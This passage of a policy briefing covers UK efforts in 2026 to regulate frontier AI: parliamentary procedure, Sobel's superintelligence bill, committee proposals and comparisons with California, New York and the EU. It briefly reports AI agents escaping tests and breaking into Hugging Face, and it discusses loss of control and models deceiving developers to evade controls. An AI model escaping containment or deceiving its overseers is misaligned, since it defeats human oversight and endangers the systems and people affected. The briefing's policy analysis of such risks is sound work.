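| Presentation | An MP gives notice of the bill and makes no speech | Poor |
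| House of Lords | A peer introduces the bill, and a ballot decides which go first | Fair in the Lords, but poor if the bill reaches the Commons |

Luck in the ballot therefore matters a great deal. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, won a place in the 2026 ballot and used it for a bill to register the operators of some automated online software, including software that gathers other people's material from the internet (UK Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, wanted to establish AISI in law, but his bill did not come up in the Lords ballot.

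The Commons normally sets aside 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills and stops debating them at 2.30pm. Opponents can keep talking until then unless supporters have the 100 MPs needed to force a vote. After 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can stop any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records MPs stopping at least three in a row this way. If nobody objects, a bill can pass its second reading without debate, as the Courts (Remote Hearings) Bill did according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 16th May 2025* (2025). The government's whips, who organise its MPs, usually make sure somebody objects to a bill ministers dislike.

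The queue for second reading is also long. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 28 bills for Friday 4 December, 17 of them from the Conservative MP for Christchurch. By contrast, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament*.

A failed bill can still change the law if ministers adopt some of its proposals. In 2024 Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to make it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. Her bill did not pass, but ministers put a similar offence into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government was already partly sympathetic to her aim, though, because Labour had promised to ban such images.

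### The AI bill that ministers promised

Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, in the same sentence that promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers, but it did not name a bill.

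No bill followed. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay first to a wish to align with the Trump administration, and later to plans for a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This hardly answered the question, since AISI's most important work is on models that nobody outside the companies developing them is using yet.

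The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no bill to place binding requirements on AI companies. It instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which could benefit them by loosening regulation. The bill would let businesses test new products in a "sandbox", a controlled trial with some of the normal rules relaxed. Lord Clement-Jones warned that, under the plans in its briefing notes, the government could set aside those rules permanently after a successful trial.

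The change of prime minister in July did not settle the matter. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office. He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Clause IV of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments already contains much the same commitment, and he did not propose to make it law.

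### Lord Holmes's bill and the debate of 4 June 2026

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried for longer than anyone else in Parliament to pass a general AI law. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to co-ordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop or use AI would have to appoint a responsible officer and allow accredited outsiders to audit their systems. The bill's principle that businesses should test AI thoroughly and transparently resembles clause I of the Seoul text, but omits the words "as appropriate". The bill sets no limit on what a model may do, and it leaves ministers to write most of the detailed rules.

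The first version of the bill passed the Lords in May 2024 and lapsed weeks later because of the general election. Holmes introduced it again on 4 March 2025, but it did not get past its first reading, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025). It lapsed again when the session ended in spring 2026.

Holmes then used a Question for Short Debate to ask what assessment the government had made of the case for a cross-sector AI bill. This Lords procedure requires a minister to reply but ends without a vote. Seventeen peers spoke in under an hour before the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied, and most had about two minutes. One peer described an American executive order as compulsory and another described the same order as voluntary, and nobody had time to settle the point.

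Most speakers wanted legislation, but they disagreed about its form. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, wanted a short bill telling existing regulators to follow common principles. Baroness Harding proposed a commission like the one that considered human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Young opposed a new regulator, arguing that red tape would favour large companies. He also argued that Anthropic had shown it had a commercial reason to be careful by giving its Mythos model to AISI. Three months later Anthropic kept a newer version of that model from AISI.

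Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked when the government would consult, whether it would regulate at the point of development, and whether it would require tests of high-risk AI before release. Lloyd gave no date and did not answer the other two questions. She repeated the argument for regulating AI at the point of use, and said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result.

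Harper asked why the government had abandoned its original commitment, and Lloyd replied that regulators understood their own sectors. Holmes then asked what happens where there is no competent regulator. Lloyd said that consistency was not always the first priority and that each market's regulator was well placed to judge, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records. Holmes's question addressed the weakest point in the government's position, because no regulator is responsible for the training and private testing of frontier models. An MP could ask Narayan almost the same question.

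### Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the ten minute rule on 8 September 2026, Stan reports. ControlAI drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill.

ControlAI's full draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives the same definition for the bill before Parliament.

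This definition avoids an argument about what intelligence is, and a court could at least understand the question. But nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the army. The definition also does not require the system to act by itself, so a model that helped a criminal gang disable police computers might fit it, although few people would call that superintelligence.

The draft also controls three kinds of "precursor", because a ban on the finished system would come too late if nobody recognised the system until it was running.

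| Precursor | What it covers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, and anything ministers add | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and, if they know, why |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions set by ministers, such as filtering training data |
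| Accelerants | AI that does AI research with "material autonomy" | A crime to pursue it intentionally |

The proposal in the third row would affect companies today. AISI told Burnham in November that developers were already using AI to build their next models. A developer in Britain could comply by having a person approve the objectives and methods before each important stage of the research. This would slow the research, presumably as intended.

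An individual who intentionally developed superintelligence, or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so, could face life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Following a voluntary commitment would be no defence to the intentional offence. In a recklessness case, the court would have to ignore precautions designed to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent its development. That might exclude much of a typical safety framework, though a judge could still consider it when sentencing.

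The draft also lets ministers order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it has broken no rule.

An offence could occur only if a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. Google DeepMind's research in London could therefore fall under the ban, while a model that OpenAI trained entirely in the United States would not. ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, which the draft would require the home secretary to seek. Without an agreement, the ban's most likely effect would be to move research out of London. The penalty for ignoring the precautions also mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which sets a timetable for reviews, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. A committee could easily correct this if the bill reached that stage.

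The government said the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was nevertheless exploring narrower measures on risks to national security.

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament listed it twelfth of 28 bills for that day, and five of the eleven ahead of it belonged to the MP for Christchurch. A debate was very unlikely from that position, and one objection would have been enough to stop the bill passing without one. The bill was not on the list for 4 December.

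Sobel's best chance of progress would have been a high place in the ballot. Even then, his bill would have needed ministers to stay neutral, and they had opposed it from the first day. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK to date, though there have been few others. The bill has at least given MPs a detailed text to debate. Ministers have to say which parts they reject, and the parts they might accept, such as the register of large users of computing power, could reappear in another bill.

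### Amendments, and how the two Houses settle a dispute

An amendment to a government bill has an advantage over a private member's bill because ministers want the government bill to pass and have found time for it. But the amendment must be relevant to the bill, so a member who wants safety tests for AI has to wait for a government bill on a related subject.

Members propose many hundreds of amendments to major bills, but only a handful succeed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2026). Many of those that succeed come from ministers and correct the drafting. At report stage in the Commons, the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs will debate, and the government can normally win any vote. In the Lords, peers can debate every relevant amendment, and no party has a majority. Serious challenges to a government bill therefore usually come from the Lords.

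If the Lords add something that the Commons rejects, the bill passes back and forth until the Houses agree, a process known as ping-pong. The Lords can insist on their amendment or offer a different one. If each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative, the bill fails, so one House normally gives way, usually the unelected Lords. The Commons can also reject an amendment because it would cost public money. By convention, the Lords do not insist after that, though they may propose something else. The Commons could use this financial ground against a Lords amendment that created a new AI regulator or gave AISI statutory duties, since either would cost public money.

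The 2025 dispute over AI and copyright shows how far the Lords can press an amendment that the Commons opposes. The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about data sharing, but Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, used it to propose that AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had trained their models on. Between 12 May and 4 June the Lords voted for versions of this four times, each time by a majority of more than 100, and the Commons rejected every one. The Commons objected partly on grounds of cost, so Kidron rewrote the amendment. In the last vote, she asked the Lords to insist on the version they had passed two days earlier. The minister replied that the government could not prejudge its consultation on copyright, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The Lords gave way a week later.

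The peers won a legal duty on ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months, but no duty on the companies. In the June 2026 debate, Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, complained that the government had put off indefinitely even a rule requiring web crawlers to identify themselves.

Kidron had famous musicians and most of the newspaper industry behind her. Peers who want rules on frontier AI have no comparable industry lobby, although they can point out that they are asking ministers to keep a manifesto promise. Judging by 2025, they could realistically hope for a deadline for the government to publish proposals, or a regular report to Parliament on whether the Seoul signatories have kept their commitments. Either would be useful, but would not require developers to do anything.

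Lords pressure may do more when ministers are already under pressure from elsewhere. De Wolfe reported for LBC that peers voted by 203 to 148 for another Kidron amendment, this time to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it a crime to supply a chatbot that nobody had assessed for the risk of promoting terrorism. The resulting Act contains the powers over unregulated chatbots that Narayan cited in May 2026. The scandal over Grok's deepfakes had already pushed ministers in the same direction, so the powers cannot be credited to the vote alone.

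### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

This government bill updates security rules for essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water, and extends them to more companies. It was not meant to regulate AI developers. When the Lords debated it on 14 July 2026, the government argued that "we regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief. But members who wanted AI rules tried to add them to this bill because it was the most suitable one before Parliament that summer.

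In written evidence to MPs in January, PauseAI UK (2026) proposed that cyber incident reports include whether AI was involved and be sent to AISI.

Sobel tabled New Clause 12 in the Commons, which would have given ministers "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI systems. Ministers could have used the powers only in an emergency where an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system, according to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). They could not have acted before such a compromise began, for example if an agent had escaped from a test but not yet broken into a relevant system.

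MPs finished with the bill on 16 June without ever voting on Sobel's clause. They voted on other amendments, defeating one about hostile states by 258 votes to 151, then passed the bill without a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Sobel urged peers to take up his proposal.

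Peers proposed similar powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. By September the government had rejected the idea. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true of a model running in another country, but it is a weaker answer for a data centre in Britain whose AI system is damaging a British hospital, which is closer to what the amendments described.

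Other peers focused on institutions. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, an idea that had been unsuccessful in the ballot. He had told the Lords in June that a future government could shut AISI overnight. Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, proposed a single regulator called the Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought a bill covering only 12 sectors was too narrow. The government rejected the single regulator too. Another of Birt's amendments would extend the bill to companies that create software for distribution, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The amendment does not mention AI, but it could arguably cover a developer that distributes its models for others to run.

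The Lords sent the bill to a Grand Committee, where peers can debate amendments but cannot vote on them. A peer who wants a vote has to bring the amendment back at report stage. Meanwhile, the debate gives ministers time to produce proposals of their own.

The measures the government announced on 12 October included a promise to explore strengthening the bill, and the wider rules around it, against AI risks to essential services. Ministers said these risks include loss of control, meaning autonomous systems that evade human oversight. They said they would work out the details, including any reporting of incidents and near misses, with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of the services.

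On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what seems to be the same clause much more dramatically, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

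Both descriptions may be right, since a clause can give ministers wide powers that they intend to use modestly. How ministers use the powers matters most for incidents like those of the summer. If the regulations apply only to hospitals, utilities and their suppliers, developers will still have no duty to report an escape. Extending them to developers could make incident reporting, which OpenAI told MPs should be mandatory, the first binding rule made with frontier AI in mind.

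Parliament will have less say over the regulations than over the bill. MPs and peers can normally only approve or reject regulations, not amend them, and rejection is rare. Members who want developers to report escapes and near misses should therefore try to get the clause to specify who must report, to whom and how quickly.

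## Proposals to turn voluntary commitments into legal duties

In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees asked ministers to replace the companies' promises with law. The JCHR wants one bill and one regulator for every kind of AI, from recruitment software to the most powerful models. The BIST Committee wants a bill aimed mainly at high-risk systems, with a new regulator working alongside AISI. Ministers were due to reply to the JCHR by 14 November, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments.

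A law that makes voluntary commitments binding must specify whom it covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for a breach. California, New York and the EU have already settled all four, and their experience is useful for judging the British proposals.

### What the BIST Committee wants

The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which is unlikely to start before spring 2027. According to the Society for Computers & Law's website, SCL, the system would work like this:

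1. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which harms are unacceptable and how much risk society should accept.
2. AISI gives ministers the technical evidence for those decisions.
3. Developers of designated high-risk systems substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.
4. A new regulator, separate from AISI, enforces the requirements.

The first step would be the biggest change from the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. It would also be the hardest step for ministers. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated a one in 10,000 chance of death a year as about the highest risk a member of the public should face from an industrial hazard. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model, so ministers would probably have to define thresholds by what a model can do, such as giving a novice usable help with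 a biological weapon, and then defend the choice in the Commons.

#### Access to models

The committee wants a legal power of access because AISI depends on the companies' consent. The usual objection is that compulsion would damage the companies' goodwill towards AISI. This has some merit, because a law can make a developer hand over a model but can't make its engineers explain what worried them during training. AISI may also need versions of a model with the safeguards switched off, and people who know how to run them.

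The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts part of this argument. It says that voluntary co-operation has made AISI's work possible and that Parliament should protect and strengthen it. But goodwill did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Companies also have reasons to co-operate that a statute would not remove, such as AISI's free testing of their safeguards. A sensible law would set a minimum and leave companies free to share more.

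There is little direct evidence about whether companies remain cooperative once the law compels them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained full powers to demand access to models only in August 2026. A similar British power would also have been hard to use against the cause of the September trouble if, as Politico reported, the White House had asked developers to hold their models back, because companies facing conflicting demands from two governments usually obey their own.

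#### Checks before release

The committee also wants independent scrutiny of safety assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system, and rules that cover development as well as deployment. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. For example, if a developer released a model that could only answer questions and two months later gave it control of a user's computer, the first assessment would be of little use in judging the updated product.

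A duty to reassess AI systems after each material change partly answers the complaint that fixed rules quickly become obsolete. Ludlam and colleagues point out that AI never reaches the market in a final version, because developers keep updating it. A one-off licence would soon be out of date, whereas this duty would continue to apply as the product changed. The difficulty is defining "material". Developers adjust their chatbots every few weeks, so a low threshold would overload evaluators with trivial changes, while a high one would let a developer reach a dangerous ability through small changes that never trigger a reassessment.

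Independent verification raises a different problem, because a verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. California legislated on independent verifiers in 2026, and Britain already has a model in finance. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority order a review of a firm by a "skilled person". The authority can appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays. An AI regulator with the same power could commission a review of a model without hiring every specialist itself or relying on one the developer had picked.

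#### Incidents and near misses

Developers would have to report both incidents and near misses. Including near misses matters because the summer's escapes injured nobody, so a narrow definition of an incident would have excluded them.

Companies may report less if they expect each report to lead to a fine. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, says Australia's parliamentary inquiry into AI wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory disclosures about potential unauthorised activity to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who send them, except over accidents and crimes.

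#### Liability and whistleblowers

A developer can often pass the risk of harm to its customers. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports the JCHR's finding that developers may use contracts to exclude liability even for harm they caused. Strict liability, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. So a hospital that bought a faulty AI system might have to compensate a patient and then find that its contract prevents it from recovering the money.

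The BIST Committee wants ministers to clarify who is responsible along the supply chain and give individuals routes to redress. Liability can apply even if no regulator foresaw the problem. But someone has to suffer harm first, and a company cannot compensate the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts it. A court case is also a poor way to enforce a promise to publish a document.

The committee also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers. Turning the voluntary commitments into legal duties would help whistleblowers even without such channels. If publishing a safety report became a legal duty, a researcher in London who revealed that the company had not published one could rely on that breach under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, and would no longer have to show that the model was likely to endanger anybody.

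#### The five approaches

The committee proposes more than the bill. It lists five approaches and warns that each has limits if ministers pursue it alone.

| Approach | What it adds | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted laws on known risks | Clear duties that a regulator can check | They miss risks that nobody has identified |
| A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm | It applies to new risks without a new Act | Companies cannot be sure in advance what satisfies it |
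| A digital rights framework | Protections and remedies for individuals | People have to know that AI affected them |
| Criminalising misuse of models for harm | It punishes people who use AI as a weapon | It does little about a careless developer |
| International co-operation and a convention | It could reach developers abroad | It depends on other governments |

A general duty looks like the most promising way to keep rules from going out of date. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and that duty still applies even though most of the machinery of 1974 has been replaced. But inspectors could judge what was practicable from accident records and industry standards, and frontier AI has few of either.

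Ministers have been keenest on the last approach. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the principles the prime minister adopted on 30 November. That is fair about the principles, but Burnham asked companies to be open, whereas the committee wants to compel them. 10 Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The committee wants ministers to publish objectives for Britain's G20 presidency within three months (by mid-February 2027), and says that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

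### The JCHR's regulator for all AI

The JCHR started from people already affected by AI, such as a job applicant rejected by software or a worker flagged for discipline by a monitoring system. It found that the law puts most responsibility on the organisation using the AI and little on the company that built it. The Equality Act 2010, for instance, covers firms that serve the public but may not cover a developer that sells only to other businesses, and the Human Rights Act 1998 applies only to public authorities.

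Its proposed bill would therefore cover the whole supply chain and sort systems by risk. Software that helps to plan a party would face light requirements, while a system posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone provided or deployed it. Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to look for and deal with risks in proportion to their role. Developers would also have to give customers enough information to do their own checks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 numbered findings.

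The committee's proposal would ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions, and leave the details to a public consultation. It would also ban the development of very powerful systems that might escape human control. The committee agreed the proposal on 9 September, the day after its chair, Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence. The committee's case for duties to test and report doesn't depend on an outright ban on development.

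The new body proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) would be the single point of contact for concerns about AI. It would test systems, run the approval scheme, keep a public record of incidents and publish mandatory codes of practice, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It could punish companies that broke the codes and order remedies for individuals without an expensive court case. To keep the rules from becoming outdated, Parliament would write broad principles into the Act and the regulator would update the details in the codes.

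A single regulator would help people who don't know where to complain. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported at least 13 UK regulators with some role in AI. But one body covering both biased recruitment software and models that can hack a government department would need two very different kinds of staff, and the everyday cases would probably take up most of its time. Ludlam and colleagues worry that it would lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and law. Lord Harper also opposed a single regulator in the June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, and wanted any new principles balanced against regulators' duties on growth.

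The two committees' plans could be combined. A regulator for frontier models could enforce duties on the few developers that train them, while existing regulators, or a co-ordinating body, dealt with AI in hiring, policing and medicine. For an MP concerned mainly with the Seoul commitments, the BIST design is the better starting point because it covers development, internal testing and release. The JCHR's plan is stronger on protecting people harmed by everyday uses of AI.

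### Should AISI become the regulator?

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. This is attractive because AISI already has staff who can test these models for dangerous abilities. Britain has a limited number of such specialists, and a separate regulator would compete for them with AISI as well as with the companies.

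The BIST Committee wants a separate regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute in effect does too. The Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended that AISI become an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers, and argued against making it a regulator. AISI would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers.

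One reason to keep testing separate from regulation is that a developer is more likely to show an unfinished model to a body that cannot fine it. Britain has a similar division in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates why aircraft crash without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Another reason is that AISI's agents caused one of the incidents in summer 2026, and a regulator that also ran the tests would have had to investigate itself.

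The JCHR proposed a compromise. It wants a separate oversight body, but it also wants to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. AISI could then compel developers to submit models but couldn't punish them. That seems reasonable, as long as the bill specifies which body decides what to conclude from AISI's findings. In October a director of AISI told MPs that it does not certify or reject models, and if the new regulator didn't either, that decision would stay with the company.

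Ministers have not said which proposal they favour, because they haven't accepted that developers need a regulator. When an MP asked in April about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan repeated the government's usual position that AI should be regulated at the point of use.

### California and New York: publish, then comply

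Sobel said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's approach to AI regulation was fit for purpose. That is arguable, but several places, unlike Britain, have now made frontier developers legally answerable for their safety documents.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It comes closest to turning the Seoul commitments into law, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when they release a new model, these companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved in them. They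 must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models inside the company, a stage that the BIST Committee identified as a gap in Britain.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law after late changes.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
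| Size of company | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in revenue | Any size, with some allowances for small firms |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
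| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws define catastrophe narrowly. In California it means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, which is a good reason for a British bill to include near misses.

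Making a company's own commitments legally binding gives it a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. It gave a different reason and had publicly supported the law, but a lawyer would have noticed that the promise was now enforceable. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025, before the law applied, so companies also weaken their commitments without a statute.

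SB 53 has two partial remedies. It lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a company cannot leave out its thresholds, and it requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law still lets each company decide how strict its thresholds are, which is why the BIST Committee's first step, in which ministers set the limits, matters.

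Vague wording also remains a problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was much like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this time an official had the authority to settle it.

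### The EU's code of practice

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could start fining developers a year later. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Signing the code gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply, while those that refuse must prove it by other means.

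This design does more to discourage companies from promising less. The code requires signatories to consider four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must set levels of risk that they consider unacceptable and explain how they will stay below them. Companies still have room for judgement, but they cannot drop a risk such as biological weapons from their frameworks. Mistral AI, which published no framework after Seoul, signed the code.

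Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still obey the Act, so a company that rejects the code faces closer scrutiny from the regulator, whereas one that abandons the Seoul commitments does not.

The EU's experience also shows how quickly AI rules can become outdated. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after such systems became popular. Thresholds based on computing power will probably become outdated too, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act. In California, officials must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but legislators have to pass them.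 If a British bill let ministers update thresholds by regulations, updates would be quicker, but Parliament would scrutinise them less closely.

Codes are also where large companies have the most influence, because few other people have the time or knowledge to argue over technical drafts. Independent experts wrote the EU's code with comments from about a thousand participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that the big developers had privileged access to the drafters. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but after industry opposition the governor and legislators agreed to cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

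TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* reports that OpenAI now wants national safety rules, with independent assessments, aimed at the biggest companies. A revenue threshold like California's would limit the rules to those companies, which largely answers the worry that small firms could not afford to comply. The threshold would not stop large companies from writing easy tests for themselves. The BIST Committee responds that firms, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them. It would help to publish companies' comments on draft codes and to fund academics and consumer groups to take part.

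### Would binding rules cost Britain investment?

Some evidence supports Jonathan Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to advanced models if tests were compulsory. Google released its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until July, and in 2024 Meta withheld image-interpreting models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. In both cases the main dispute was over personal data, so they show that rules can delay products, but not that safety tests would.

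SB 53 did not drive OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta out of California, but that is weak evidence about Britain, because the companies already had their headquarters and many of their staff in California. Britain would also be an easier market to skip than the EU, with about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million.

The BIST Committee argues that safeguards would help growth by making people trust AI. It uses OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures estimate what AI might do for productivity, not whether a regulator would speed its adoption. But Narayan made a similar point to the JCHR in February, saying that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. So ministers can't easily dismiss the committee's reasoning,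 even though neither side has measured the effect.

Australia may soon provide better evidence on Reynolds's argument. On 10 November its government announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating there, including independent evaluation and prompt incident reports. The parliamentary inquiry wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes, which includes AISI. Australia has less than half of Britain's population, so Reynolds's argument will look much weaker if developers accept its terms. It will look much stronger if they withdraw models from Australian customers.

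### One late safety report under each regime

Suppose an American developer with $10 billion in annual revenue promises in its safety framework to publish a safety report with every new model. In March 2027 it releases a model in Britain, the EU, California and New York. The model was trained with three times the computing power of California's threshold. The developer calls the model experimental and publishes the report three weeks later, much as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

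| Regime | Is it a breach? | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Britain today | Of the company's promise, but probably of no law | Questions, letters and bad publicity |
| California | Yes, from the day of release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, from the day of release | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU, for a signatory of the code | Perhaps not, if it sent the AI Office an interim report on time | If it sent nothing, up to $300 million |
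| BIST Committee's proposal | Yes, if ministers had designated the system high-risk | Whatever penalty the bill set |
| JCHR's proposal | Yes, if the system needed approval and the developer had not obtained it | Sanctions from the new body |

Calling the release "experimental" would do little to protect the developer in California. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a publicly available model would be hard to fit into that exception. The attorney general could argue that the company had broken the law twice, by missing the report and by ignoring its own framework. Two maximum fines would total $2 million, or 0.02% of the company's revenue. A company might accept the fines if it expected to earn more than that from an early release.

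The EU's maximum is 150 times larger, but its code gives more time. A signatory that sends the AI Office an interim report by the release date has up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The report goes to officials, and the code requires the company to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore satisfy the regulator without publishing anything for British MPs or the public to read.

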